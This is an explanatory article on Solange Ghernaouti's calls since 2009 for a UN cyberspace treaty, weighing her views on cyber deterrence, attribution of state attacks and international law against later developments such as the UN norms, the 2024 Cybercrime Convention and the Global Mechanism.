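# Solange Ghernaouti's case for a cyberspace treaty and cyber peace

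## Who is Solange Ghernaouti, and what has she asked governments to do?

Solange Ghernaouti is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland who works on computer network security. In 2009 she began to argue that governments should negotiate a treaty at the United Nations defining acceptable conduct in cyberspace, meaning the internet and the computers, data and services connected to it. She first proposed it with a Norwegian judge, Stein Schjolberg, under the name Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime. By 2010 she was calling it a cyberspace treaty.

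Ghernaouti designed telecommunications networks before she specialised in protecting them, according to *A pioneer of cyberspace*, Brocard's (2017) profile in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*. She took her doctorate in computing and telecommunications in Paris in 1986, and a year later she became a professor at the business school in Lausanne. Her projects there cover the social, economic and political sides of security as well as the technology. She directs the university's Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group and is an associate fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, *Prof. Solange Ghernaouti*). Her training is in computing, not law, which helps to explain why she wrote the original proposal with a judge.

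Her books and articles up to 2011 appeared under the name Solange Ghernaouti-Hélie, which her publisher, EPFL Press, still uses in its biography of her.

### Kinds of attack

The word "cyberattack" covers acts that differ mainly in who commits them and why. In cybercrime, a person or gang breaks into computers, or uses them for fraud or extortion, usually for money. In espionage, someone secretly takes information, without necessarily damaging anything, and the victim may not notice for years. In an attack by a state, a government or someone it has hired uses networks to disrupt or destroy something in another country for a political or military purpose.

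Suppose an intruder gets into an electricity company's network. Selling the customers' bank details would be a crime, and copying the plans of the grid for a foreign intelligence service would be espionage. If that service later used the same access to cut off the power, that would be an attack by a state. Until the power went out, the company's engineers might see much the same traces in all three cases.

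Ghernaouti discussed these categories in *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir* (2011), an article for a French journal read by corporate security managers. Her example of a destructive tool was Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged industrial control equipment at Iranian nuclear sites. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. She thought interference with air traffic control, pipelines or gas networks could count as an act of war. She was equally interested in people who don't fit neatly into any category. "Hacktivists" attack websites for a political cause, sometimes on behalf of a country that never asked them to. Mercenaries practise on civilian targets, becoming richer and more expensive to hire, and then use the same skills and tools to work for governments.

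According to Brocard, the Islamic State apparently hacked the website of Ghernaouti's own group in 2015. The Islamic State was neither an ordinary criminal gang nor a recognised government.

Espionage is not limited to states either. Vie publique, the French government's public information service, quotes Guillaume Poupard, then head of the national agency for the security of information systems, as saying that competing companies carried out most cyber espionage in France. The broad division is still in official use, however. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs says people increasingly misuse cyberspace for crime, power politics and intelligence gathering.

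The applicable law depends on the category. Crime falls under national criminal law and agreements between police forces and courts. An attack by one state on another raises questions under the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, so countries mostly prosecute spies under their own criminal law. Anyone proposing a single treaty on conduct in cyberspace must therefore decide how much of this to cover. In 2010, Ghernaouti wanted broad coverage, with a common understanding of cybercrime, cyberterrorism "and other forms of cyber threats".

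### Kinds of rule

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. It may also be called a convention or a protocol, though a protocol often supplements an earlier treaty. Governments usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, after whatever approval their constitutions require. If a treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not bind them to its terms.

Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001, and the convention entered into force in 2004. *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2011) reports that by January 2011 thirty states had ratified it and another seventeen, including the United Kingdom and Sweden, had signed without ratifying. Russia, then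 a member of the Council of Europe, had not signed.

In a voluntary norm, unlike a treaty, states declare what they expect of one another without creating a legal obligation. A government that ignores the norm may face criticism or diplomatic trouble, but it breaks the law only if the norm repeats something international law already requires. The main examples in this field are the eleven norms of responsible state behaviour agreed at the United Nations in 2015. *Droit international et normes pour le cyberespace* (Delerue, Douzet and Géry, 2020) places both international law and these norms at the centre of the UN talks on digital technology and security, which were then running in two separate groups.

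A cyberspace treaty is usually compared to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which sets general principles for what states may do in space. Legris and Walas, in *Regulation of Cyberspace by International Law*, found a handful of specialised conventions that can apply to cyberspace but no multilateral equivalent of that treaty. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, binds the states that join it, but it deals with crime and with cooperation between police and courts rather than setting a general code of conduct for states.

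### The expert group at the ITU

Ghernaouti and Schjolberg both served on the High-Level Experts Group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and their proposal grew out of the group's work. On 17 May 2007 the agency's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, launched the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a framework for coordinating the international response to online threats. He appointed the group to advise him on the agenda, with Schjolberg as chairman.

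The group had a modest mandate. According to ITU's *An Agenda for Change, A Global Strategy*, its members were to analyse current threats and the available defences, anticipate new problems, and put strategic options and proposals to the Secretary-General within two years. They could not submit proposals to the ITU's conferences or its Council, and the agency's own branches were responsible for refining and carrying out the group's recommendations. The plan was for fifty members: twenty from industry, ten from governments, five each from international organisations, academic institutions and civil society, and five individual experts. Membership eventually passed a hundred.

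At the first meeting, in Geneva on 5 October 2007, the experts divided the work into five areas. ITU's *First Meeting of HLEG* lists them with their leaders, and the group's final report shows what each came to include:

- Legal measures, under Schjolberg, dealt with criminal law and powers of investigation. Police in one country can often help those in another only if both countries treat the act as a crime, so differences between national laws give offenders somewhere safe to work from.
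- Technical and procedural measures covered protection, the detection of threats and the response to incidents. An Estonian professor, Jaak Tepandi, and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, led this area.
- Organisational structures meant the bodies a country needs: a national council, a national authority and an emergency response team for computer incidents, with a worldwide system of warning above them. Ghernaouti led this with Taïeb Debbagh, a senior Moroccan official.
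- Capacity building meant raising skills and awareness, from governments down to ordinary users. Ghernaouti led this too, with Ivar Tallo of the UN's training institute.
- International cooperation took in the sharing of information, joint exercises, and partnerships between governments and companies. Officials from Malaysia and South Africa led it.

In *Global Strategic Report* (Schjolberg, Gercke and colleagues, 2008), Ghernaouti is a contributing author of the chapters on two of the five areas, organisational structures and capacity building, but not of the chapter on law, whose main author and editor was Schjolberg. Her later calls for a treaty also give considerable space to national institutions, education and a "cybersecurity culture", alongside the legal demands.

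The report also doesn't represent the views of governments. The experts took part in a personal capacity and at their own expense, and Schjolberg acknowledged in his foreword that they had not reached full consensus on everything. All of them agreed on the broad points that action was vital and that the ITU had an important role. One disagreement was over the Council of Europe's convention. Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie recalled in 2011 that many members had insisted on describing it as merely a regional example, and that many countries wanted to use it as a reference "and nothing more". On this account, a European convention would not be accepted as the global text, which left room for a new one at the United Nations.

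The ITU was still discussing the Agenda's role in its work at its 2018 conference in Dubai, after the group had ended. According to an ITU document, the agency's Council received a report from Schjolberg in 2019 that advised it to draw up guidelines for making better use of the Agenda.

### Her calls, from 2009 to 2017

Ghernaouti made her first call to governments jointly with Schjolberg, in *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*, published in Oslo in 2009 and subtitled "An initiative for peace and security in cyberspace". Schjolberg presented the idea that November in Sharm el-Sheikh at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the internet but do not negotiate agreements. He presented it again in April 2010 at the Twelfth United Nations Congress on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice in Salvador, Brazil. The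 paper for that congress already had "A Cyberspace Treaty" in its title.

The governments at Salvador were more cautious. Their closing declaration led the UN's crime commission to seek an expert group, open to all states, to study cybercrime and options for new legal or other responses. The study could lead to a treaty but did not commit any government to one.

That July, Ghernaouti made the case under her own name in *We need a Cyberspace Treaty* (2010), a short article based on her contribution to that year's follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on digital development. She cited Schjolberg's two presentations and said she wished to reinforce the idea. She wrote that regional and bilateral agreements would not be enough, and proposed that the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that prepares draft treaties, consider drafting a convention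 or protocol. She added that governments would also have to harmonise their cybercrime laws and cooperate through their police and courts, with "a real will to do this".

Ghernaouti presented a binding Global Protocol as a follow-up to the expert group's reports that would turn advice into obligation. She observed that the ITU's Agenda "encourages" countries to develop national cybersecurity programmes and to cooperate, while the protocol "should commit them to do so". She also expected the negotiations themselves to be useful, because rich and poor countries saw the subject differently and would have to agree on common definitions. She had some experience of that divide from writing the ITU's reference guide to cybersecurity for developing countries.

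Two texts followed in 2011. The second edition of the joint book replaced "Protocol" in the title with "Treaty", though the University of Lausanne's catalogue still lists it under the old title, *A Global Protocol on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (2011). The preface calls for a treaty "or a set of treaties" at UN level. A footnote credits Ghernaouti with the material on cybersecurity issues, so she may not have drafted every legal clause in the book.

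Her French article on cyber conflict, the second of the two, appeared that October and is a better guide to her own position. Near the end, she pointed out that cyberspace, unlike other common spaces, had no international treaty governing it. She proposed a global approach to security that "could" rest on one or more international cyberspace treaties, together with suitable national and international organisations. Her tone was milder than in 2010. She now presented a treaty as one of several supports for security, and gave more space to the idea of a permanent international body.

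In 2013 Ghernaouti published *Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace*, a book whose title combines subjects she had been covering in articles. That December, she described cyber risk as a worldwide emergency in *Le cyberespace*, a two-page piece for a Swiss financial newspaper. She did not ask for a treaty there, but the omission matters little in so short an article.

By September 2017, Brocard reported, Ghernaouti was fighting for a different instrument, a Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace that would set out users' rights and the limits of acceptable practice. A declaration is usually a statement of principles, and governments can endorse one without ratifying anything. Brocard's profile does not make clear whether she meant the declaration to lead to a treaty or replace one.

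That campaign is the latest of her calls that can be firmly dated. She has kept a blog on the website of the newspaper *Le Temps* since 2018 and has continued to lecture. The opening slides of her October 2023 talk, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, are about dependence on digital networks and the centralisation of control over them. She may well have repeated the demand for a treaty since 2017, but the dated evidence shows her calling for a treaty from 2009 to 2011 and for the declaration in 2017.

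## Why do cyber arms races and hidden attackers lead her to a treaty?

Ghernaouti's fullest account of online conflict between states is her French article of October 2011. She moves quickly between subjects and doesn't explain how her warnings about armies and hackers connect with the treaty near the end. Put in order, her argument is roughly as follows.

Armed forces have moved into a network that until recently was largely civilian. Ghernaouti called this a "reappropriation", because the American military had started the internet's development in the 1960s. Soldiers were using civilian equipment for surveillance and espionage, and people had begun to talk of cyberforces and cyberarmies. The most developed countries were the most exposed, because their armies and economies depended on computers.

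Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but Ghernaouti thought many more might launch a massive computer attack or respond to one. She ranked China first in potential strength, using the crude measure of how many internet users it had. There were 477 million in March 2011, and all of them might become fighters if they were patriotic enough.

The line between soldier and civilian also blurs. Volunteers can find attack tools and instructions online, and governments can hire mercenaries. A military botnet is a network of hijacked computers under remote control, and some of them would be family laptops. Ghernaouti compared such a botnet to fighters who have infiltrated a country and take their orders from abroad.

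Ghernaouti credited cyber deterrence for the fact that massive attacks were possible but had not fully materialised. She argued that governments able to answer cyberwar with cyberwar kept one another in check through fear of retaliation, much as nuclear powers do, and that the Cold War was giving way to a "Code war". She admitted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was exaggerated. She also thought that nobody would gain from destroying the internet altogether.

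Ghernaouti does not use the phrase "arms race" for this in her 2010 or 2011 article, but others do. Dahinden (2022), in *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, starts from "the arms race in cyberspace" and looks to arms control for lessons. Burgers and Robinson, in *Keep Dreaming*, also see an accelerating race, but argue that arms control would not work. Ghernaouti's concern extended beyond weapons to the military use of a network that everyone shares.

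The most plausible link to a treaty is that fear of retaliation restrains only governments that expect their victims to identify them. It does little to deter mercenaries and volunteers, or a state that hides behind them. Ghernaouti-Hélie didn't spell this out in 2011, but the year before she had argued more directly that if cyberspace was becoming a "global economic and military battleground", it was time to settle what was acceptable there.

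Others shared her diagnosis. In *La cyberguerre*, Arpagian (2010) had already described a masked enemy who attacked private targets as well as states. He concluded that armies should adapt their strategy, whereas she wanted governments to agree on rules.

### Does deterrence work?

In 2010 Ghernaouti wrote that a UN framework would be the best way to deter cyber threats. In 2011 she wrote that the countries that could claim to be ready for a massive attack were those with a powerful offensive force and strategic alliances, and that threatening a destructive counter-attack was a proven method of defence. Yet her 2010 article had listed acts of retaliation alongside crises and crimes.

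The two positions can be partly reconciled by reading the 2011 passage as a description of how states protect themselves without a treaty. She added straight afterwards that security also depends on diplomacy and cooperation. She also argued that military deterrence cannot work if it scrupulously obeys the laws against computer crime. Active defence means acting against the attacker's systems instead of only protecting one's own, and breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries. "Digital havens", her term for countries where computer crime is not illegal, made this problem worse. A treaty could define when a state may strike back, but she did not say when that should be.

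If strong offensive forces make a country ready, the countries with such forces have the least reason to accept limits, and her articles offer those governments little in return.

She may also have overrated deterrence. Guiffard (2026), in *De la dissuasion aux stratégies opaques*, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails almost completely. A nuclear power displays its missiles so that enemies will believe the threat, but a government that revealed which foreign networks it had entered would tell its enemies which ones to clean. A routine software update can disable a cyber weapon overnight, and using the weapon gives the victim part of its code. Well-prepared victims can also recover quickly. Victims can't easily decide what to punish, because spying and sabotage look alike at first.

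Guiffard points to the American record. President Obama negotiated with China in 2015 to stop its attacks, but they continued. In 2018 US Cyber Command began regular operations against its adversaries, and Chinese groups have kept breaking in. He also cites a rise in security incidents known to the French cybersecurity agency, from 831 in 2022 to 1,361 in 2025, though such totals are weak evidence of whether governments can deter one another.

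None of this quite refutes Ghernaouti, whose claim was about massive attacks rather than everyday intrusions. Guiffard accepts that cyber weapons can help to deter a conventional war. But he thinks massive attacks have not happened because complex operations are slow and expensive, and even Russia could not sustain many of them in Ukraine. If he is right, the calm she observed was poor evidence for deterrence, and a large population of internet users is not much of a military asset.

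He also draws the opposite conclusion about policy, arguing that France and its allies should attack more often because international rules will never fully stabilise cyberspace. Doubts about deterrence therefore don't lead to a treaty by themselves, and much of Ghernaouti's case depends on the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

### An attack through three countries

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack. Ghernaouti thought it was difficult because attackers work through intermediaries, both technical ones such as botnets and people such as hired hackers. Attacks also almost always cross equipment in neutral or allied countries, which helps the attacker. The victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker is a lone hacker, a criminal gang, a mercenary, an army, or some combination of them.

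*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by two Chinese and two European legal scholars, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution identifies where an operation came from and how it worked. In political attribution, a government publicly blames someone. Legal attribution makes a state responsible for an act under international law. A victim state needs it before taking countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to make the other state stop.

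Suppose somebody wipes the control computers of a national electricity grid. The commands come from a dentist's server in an allied country, a university computer in a neutral one, and a small company's server in a hostile state. The owners of these machines know nothing about the attack.

If the grid operator has kept good logs, its engineers can show when the intruder entered, what the malware did and which three machines sent the commands, but not who controlled those machines. The server in the hostile state looks suspicious, but UN experts agreed in 2015 that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame that country. Some writers would make the country of origin prove its innocence. Chen and colleagues found no such rule in existing law, and here it would also put the ally and the neutral country under suspicion.

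The investigators then need to examine the machines. Police in the allied country copy the dentist's disk and find the address of another computer that was sending it instructions. The neutral country's courts take months to approve a similar request, and the hostile state refuses. The victim's intelligence service could break into the company's server, perhaps illegally. The Chinese scholars would not let a government base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence, while their European colleagues would allow it but still hold the government responsible for the break-in.

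If the controlling computer appeared in earlier attacks and the program shares code with one used by a known group, that group becomes the likely suspect. But an impostor could have copied its methods to mislead investigators. A government might still announce that the group was "highly likely" to be responsible.

Linking the group to a state is even harder. If its members are military intelligence officers acting in their official role, the state is responsible even if they exceeded their orders. If they are hired hackers, the victim must show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Most lawyers take control to mean "effective control" of the particular operation from beginning to end, a standard the International Court of Justice set out in 1986. Proof that the state gave the hackers money, tools and a safe place to work is not enough to make it responsible, but an intercepted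 order to attack the grid could be.

Some lawyers prefer a looser test of "overall control", which would cover a state that finances or equips an organised armed group and helps plan its activities. Many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet even this test.

The victim may be confident about who attacked it and still be unable to prove that a state is legally responsible. On the prevailing view, it also needs stronger proof for a more severe response. If it retaliated by shutting down the suspected state's power grid and turned out to be wrong about that state's responsibility, it would itself have broken international law.

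More recent research supports Ghernaouti's account of mercenaries. Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes eight degrees of state involvement, from governments that prosecute hackers to governments that carry out attacks themselves. Some governments in between tolerate hackers, encourage them or supply them with intelligence. Mraz also reports that state-linked attackers used both criminals and their tools in 2025.

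### Estonia and Stuxnet

In 2007, after Estonia decided to move a Soviet war memorial, three weeks of attacks swamped the websites of its banks, newspapers and government. Russia denied involvement. Ghernaouti nevertheless gave "Russia against Estonia" as an example of attacks that can serve a state's strategy of aggression, intimidation or retaliation. She also wrote that it was difficult to prove that a state was directly or indirectly responsible for such acts.

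Just before the example, Ghernaouti says that if states are behind such attacks, the attacks may be part of a strategy. The "if" makes her accusation less definite, but she still named Russia without giving any evidence. ALAI's *The cyber arms race* says only that the attacks were "launched from Russia", which leaves open who ordered them. Her example is best read as a political judgement.

The attacks on Estonia, which stopped websites from working, are also weak support for Ghernaouti's more alarming language. She wrote that attacks on essential services and factories would spare civilians no more than the bombing of Hiroshima did. Bortzmeyer (2012), in *La cyberguerre n'aura pas lieu*, remarked that it was easy to mock a "cyberwar" that produced no "cyberdead".

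Stuxnet is better evidence that an attack can have physical effects. It is also a good example of the attribution problem she describes. Fifteen years after its discovery, Chen and colleagues cited it as a possible case of a state directing hackers, "should its attribution ever be proved".

### Governments that name the attacker

Governments have since become much more willing to accuse one another. According to *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025), the United States began publicly attributing attacks to foreign states in 2014, Britain in 2017, and Germany and the Netherlands in 2018. France held back for longer because it had less intelligence to draw on than the English-speaking allies and its officials thought private conversations worked better.

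That changed on 29 April 2025, when France blamed Russia's GRU for attacks by a group known as APT28 in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The targets included about a dozen French organisations since 2021 and the television station TV5Monde in 2015. The same day, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published a technical report on the group, *Ciblage et compromission d'entités françaises au moyen du mode opératoire d'attaque APT28* (2025). Irish (2025) reported for Reuters, in *In first, France accuses Russian intelligence of repeated cyber attacks*, that Paris had never before blamed the Russian state on the basis of its own intelligence. Two weeks later, President Macron said France would make such attributions systematically.

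In December 2025 attackers tried to use a destructive program against Poland's electricity network, a case that resembles the imaginary attack on the grid. Britain and the European Union attributed the attempt to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service the following July, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). The attack failed, but the British government said it could have cut off power to 500,000 people in midwinter. B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien giver Rusland ansvar for cyberangreb i Europa* (2026) reports that Britain and the EU also announced sanctions against Russian cyber networks, and that the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said Russia could not hide behind proxy groups.

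So Ghernaouti's account of attribution now looks too pessimistic, at least for large Western countries with good intelligence. It also leaves out politics, since governments that named no attacker probably sometimes knew who was responsible and kept quiet for diplomatic reasons. France took ten years to blame the GRU for the attack on TV5Monde, although allies and private companies had been linking APT28 to the GRU since 2018. Jalabert and colleagues quote Guillaume Poupard, the former head of France's cybersecurity agency, as saying that attribution to a state is ultimately a political decision.

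Even so, a public accusation may not convince anyone who doesn't already trust the accuser. When Romania blamed the Russian-linked group Turla in November 2026 for an attack on a government body, Russia's embassy denied that Moscow had controlled it and said Romania had provided no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla*. Among governments that have published their legal positions, Chen and colleagues found none that accepts a duty to disclose the evidence behind an accusation. Some cases never reach a public accusation. In the same month, the Kremlin dismissed speculation that Russia was behind attacks on European supermarket freezers, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026).

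Western governments now use public attribution and sanctions as part of their deterrence strategies, according to RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. These measures don't seem to have deterred APT28. The security company Symantec reported in October 2026 that the group had breached two NATO defence contractors and a law enforcement agency (Starks, 2026, *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency*).

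### Does better attribution help the case for a treaty?

If attackers were untraceable, a treaty would face the same problem as deterrence, because a government could sign it, keep hiring hackers and deny everything. Better attribution removes one of the strongest objections to Ghernaouti's proposal. But it also weakens one of her reasons for making it, because governments that can identify attackers and impose sanctions together may feel they don't need a treaty.

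Sanctions, however, only require a group of allies to convince one another. To enforce a treaty, its members would need a finding that countries outside that group could accept, and there is little agreement on how to reach one. The Chinese scholars in Chen's group think a state should meet a minimum standard of evidence before taking countermeasures, and warn that accusations without published evidence increase the risk of mistakes. The European scholars reply that international law sets no particular standard outside the courts, and that a state that acts on a false attribution bears the legal risk.

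A treaty could settle that disagreement by fixing how much proof an accuser needs and who should examine it. In her 2010 appeal, Ghernaouti asked for common definitions of the threats but did not mention common standards of proof. Now that governments accuse one another so often, the need for those standards is a better reason for a treaty than the claim that nobody can find the attacker.

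## What would her treaty contain, and how much of it have states agreed?

Ghernaouti wrote in October 2011 that the treaties on war did not suit conflict in cyberspace. She thought the law on cybercrime was also inadequate, because it conflicted with active defence and reprisals, which every military doctrine includes.

She didn't name the rules of war that fail online, but the rest of her article suggests some candidates. One is the rule that soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, which is difficult when the attackers are volunteers or hijacked home computers.

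Governments usually reply that existing law already applies. In 2013 a UN group of government experts, with members from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, covers what states do with computers. A later group agreed in 2021 that the laws of armed conflict apply to cyber operations during war. On this view, a commander who switches off a hospital's ventilators through its network breaks the same rule as one who shells the building.

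Some law already applies in cyberspace, but it is much less clear for operations that happen in peacetime and break nothing physical, as most do. France holds that breaking into French systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain recognises no separate rule against violating sovereignty in this way. Lawyers also disagree about whether wiping a country's tax records during a war counts as destroying an object.

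Her complaint about reprisals is weaker. The UN Charter generally forbids armed reprisals in peacetime, including those that use malware, so cybercrime law is not the main obstacle to them. A government can also authorise its soldiers to enter foreign computers, which usually protects them from prosecution at home but not in the country where the computers are.

### From the 2010 article to the 2011 draft

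In her 2010 article, Ghernaouti-Hélie asked for rules of conduct, common definitions, harmonised criminal laws and police cooperation. She also asked for measures to prevent attacks, such as removing weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

Her most ambitious demand was that serious crimes against peace and security committed through the internet be crimes under international law "whether or not they were punishable under national law". A hacker in a digital haven has little to fear from the local police. But if the attack were a crime under international law, as genocide is, another country or an international court might be able to try the hacker.

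Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie cited the International Law Commission's 1996 draft code of crimes against the peace and security of mankind as a precedent. It isn't an encouraging precedent, because governments never adopted the code as a treaty, although it influenced the statute of the International Criminal Court.

The joint book lists forbidden acts in a draft treaty of 23 articles, which her 2010 article does not do. Eight of the draft's twelve articles on offences follow the Council of Europe's convention and cover acts such as illegal access to a computer, interception, fraud and child pornography. The other four deal with identity theft, massive attacks on critical networks, terrorism, and preparing tools for a cybercrime. The rest of the draft covers police powers, jurisdiction and cooperation.

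The draft treaty is much narrower than the one she had called for. Article 1 leaves legal definitions to each country, which largely defeats the purpose of agreeing on them. Every offence, even an attack that paralyses a country's banks, is a crime only under domestic law. The demand for international crimes appears only in the preface. A later chapter discusses setting up a branch of the International Criminal Court or a special tribunal in Singapore, next to a centre that INTERPOL was planning there, but the draft articles create neither.

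The draft's provisions also punish people rather than states. No article restricts what a government may order its armed forces to do or defines when active defence is lawful. The draft would therefore not have closed the gap that Ghernaouti described later that year.

The articles also leave out prevention, although it fills much of the chapter she wrote alone. In that chapter, she wanted every country to have a security strategy and a central point of contact, teach security from school onwards, and get manufacturers to build it into their products. She also warned that countries differ too much for a single global answer to meet all their needs, which is sensible but in some tension with her demand for common rules.

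Schjolberg went on drafting without her, so his later proposals are not evidence of her views. In a foreword dated March 2016, Schjolberg (2019) asked for a global "Convention or Declaration" for cyberspace. His next text, *A Proposal for a United Nations Convention on Cybercrime* (Schjolberg, 2023), combined the UN negotiators' working draft with articles from the Council of Europe's convention. He added an article making INTERPOL responsible for coordinating cybercrime investigations worldwide and a clause leaving each state free to conduct cyber activities abroad unless international law forbids them. That clause falls far short of a code of conduct for governments.

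### A fifth common space?

Ghernaouti called cyberspace the fifth "common space", after land, sea, air and outer space, and argued that it needed law and coordination as they did. The list is strange in legal terms because most land and the air above it belong to countries, unlike the high seas and outer space. It looks more like armed forces' list of the places where they fight.

Cyberspace is also less like the high seas than it seems to its users. Messages travel through cables, exchanges and data centres that all have owners. Apart from satellites and undersea cables, nearly all of this equipment stands on the territory of a state that can tax it, search it or switch it off. The UN experts of 2013 accepted that states have jurisdiction over the equipment on their territory, and Schjolberg wrote the same principle into his draft.

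Civil aviation would have been a better comparison. Each state controls its own airspace, but nearly all of them have joined a 1944 convention with common rules because their aircraft need to fly through one another's airspace. Countries depend on one another's networks in much the same way, which is a good enough reason for a treaty even though those networks have owners.

### An atomic energy agency for computers

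By 2011 people were sometimes suggesting a non-proliferation treaty for cyber weapons, like the one for nuclear weapons. Ghernaouti thought this would not be enough. The nuclear treaty was essential, she wrote, but it had not helped prevent the disaster at Japan's Fukushima power station that March, because the disaster was not an act of war. The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, was useful afterwards in coordinating the response and working out preventive measures. She wanted an equivalent body to promote public safety and the harmless use of information technology.

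She had a point about accidents, which a ban on weapons wouldn't prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. But the International Atomic Energy Agency existed before Fukushima and didn't prevent that disaster. Its safety standards are mostly advisory, and its safety experts generally visit power stations by invitation.

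The agency also checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, a job Ghernaouti did not discuss. Its inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and install cameras. They could not track cyber weapons in similar ways, because anyone can copy a program in seconds and hide it on a memory stick. If inspectors found a program that attacked the controls of power stations, the army could say it used the program to test its own power stations, which might well be true. The joint draft of 2011 exempts tools for authorised testing. Governments would also refuse to show inspectors their best programs, because these often depend on an unrepaired flaw, which somebody would repair once the inspectors reported it.

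A cyber agency could inspect other things, such as whether hospitals and electricity companies had fixed known weaknesses and kept usable backups. After an attack, it could examine the damaged machines at the victim's request and publish findings that countries outside the victim's alliance might believe. It could also call each government's emergency contact in the middle of the night to check that someone answered. This safety work is close to what Ghernaouti had in mind, but it would not reveal whether a state was preparing an attack.

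### The norms, the Convention and the Global Mechanism

Since 2011 states have agreed to parts of what she wanted, in three separate places. The table compares her 2010 demands with the results.

| Her demand | UN norms (2015) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Global Mechanism (agreed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | None | Technical terms and a list of offences | Discussion only |
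| Limits on states' conduct | Yes, but voluntary | None | Discussion of the norms and of international law |
| Serious attacks as international crimes | No | No, only national crimes | No |
| Harmonised criminal law | No | Yes, with reservations | No |
| Police cooperation | A general promise | Detailed duties | No |
| Prevention | Protection of infrastructure, reporting of flaws | A chapter of measures | Help for countries with fewer resources |
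| Drafting by the International Law Commission | No, by government experts | No, by a committee of governments | No, by a working group of governments |

The eleven norms come closest to her idea of a code of conduct. Among other things, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, should help a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and should not interfere with one another's computer emergency teams. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is weaker than it looks, because it covers only damage "contrary to" states' obligations under international law, and governments are still arguing about that law.

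The Convention covers the criminal-law half of her proposal. States that join must outlaw offences that largely match those in the joint draft, including illegal access, interception, interference with data, forgery and fraud. The Convention leaves out the draft's separate offences of terrorism and massive attacks, though a country may treat damage to critical information infrastructure as an aggravating circumstance. It also sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and creates a 24-hour cooperation network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. The joint authors had thought such a network unnecessary in a treaty because INTERPOL and the G8 countries already ran their own.

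The Convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted only three on 4 December 2026, along with 96 signatures. The United States had not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that several countries, including Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and India, signed only after the opening ceremony in October 2025. The Convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

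The three ratifications came from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all with reservations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, each country opted out of the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Azerbaijan will prosecute interference with data only if it causes serious harm. The 2011 joint draft would also have allowed this exception.

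The Global Mechanism is a permanent UN forum on international security in cyberspace. It held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, under the Salvadoran ambassador Egriselda López. The agenda covered threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with fewer resources, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Australia and Egypt lead a working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead one on the skills and institutions needed to protect it. Governments also discussed their directory of contact points, which officials can use when an incident crosses a border.

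This is the nearest thing to the international body that Ghernaouti proposed, but it is a place for governments to talk, and it has no inspectors and cannot investigate an attack. It decides by consensus, so one government can stop it from drafting a treaty. The General Assembly could still open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the Convention in 2019, when 79 states voted in favour and 60 against. The Assembly adopted the finished text by consensus five years later.

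### Objections to a binding treaty

Human-rights groups fear that the Convention will help governments pursue their critics. It lets countries ask one another for electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If insulting the president carries up to five years in prison, a blog post could qualify. The country that receives the request may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law or if it believes the prosecution is political, but two repressive governments would have no reason to refuse each other.

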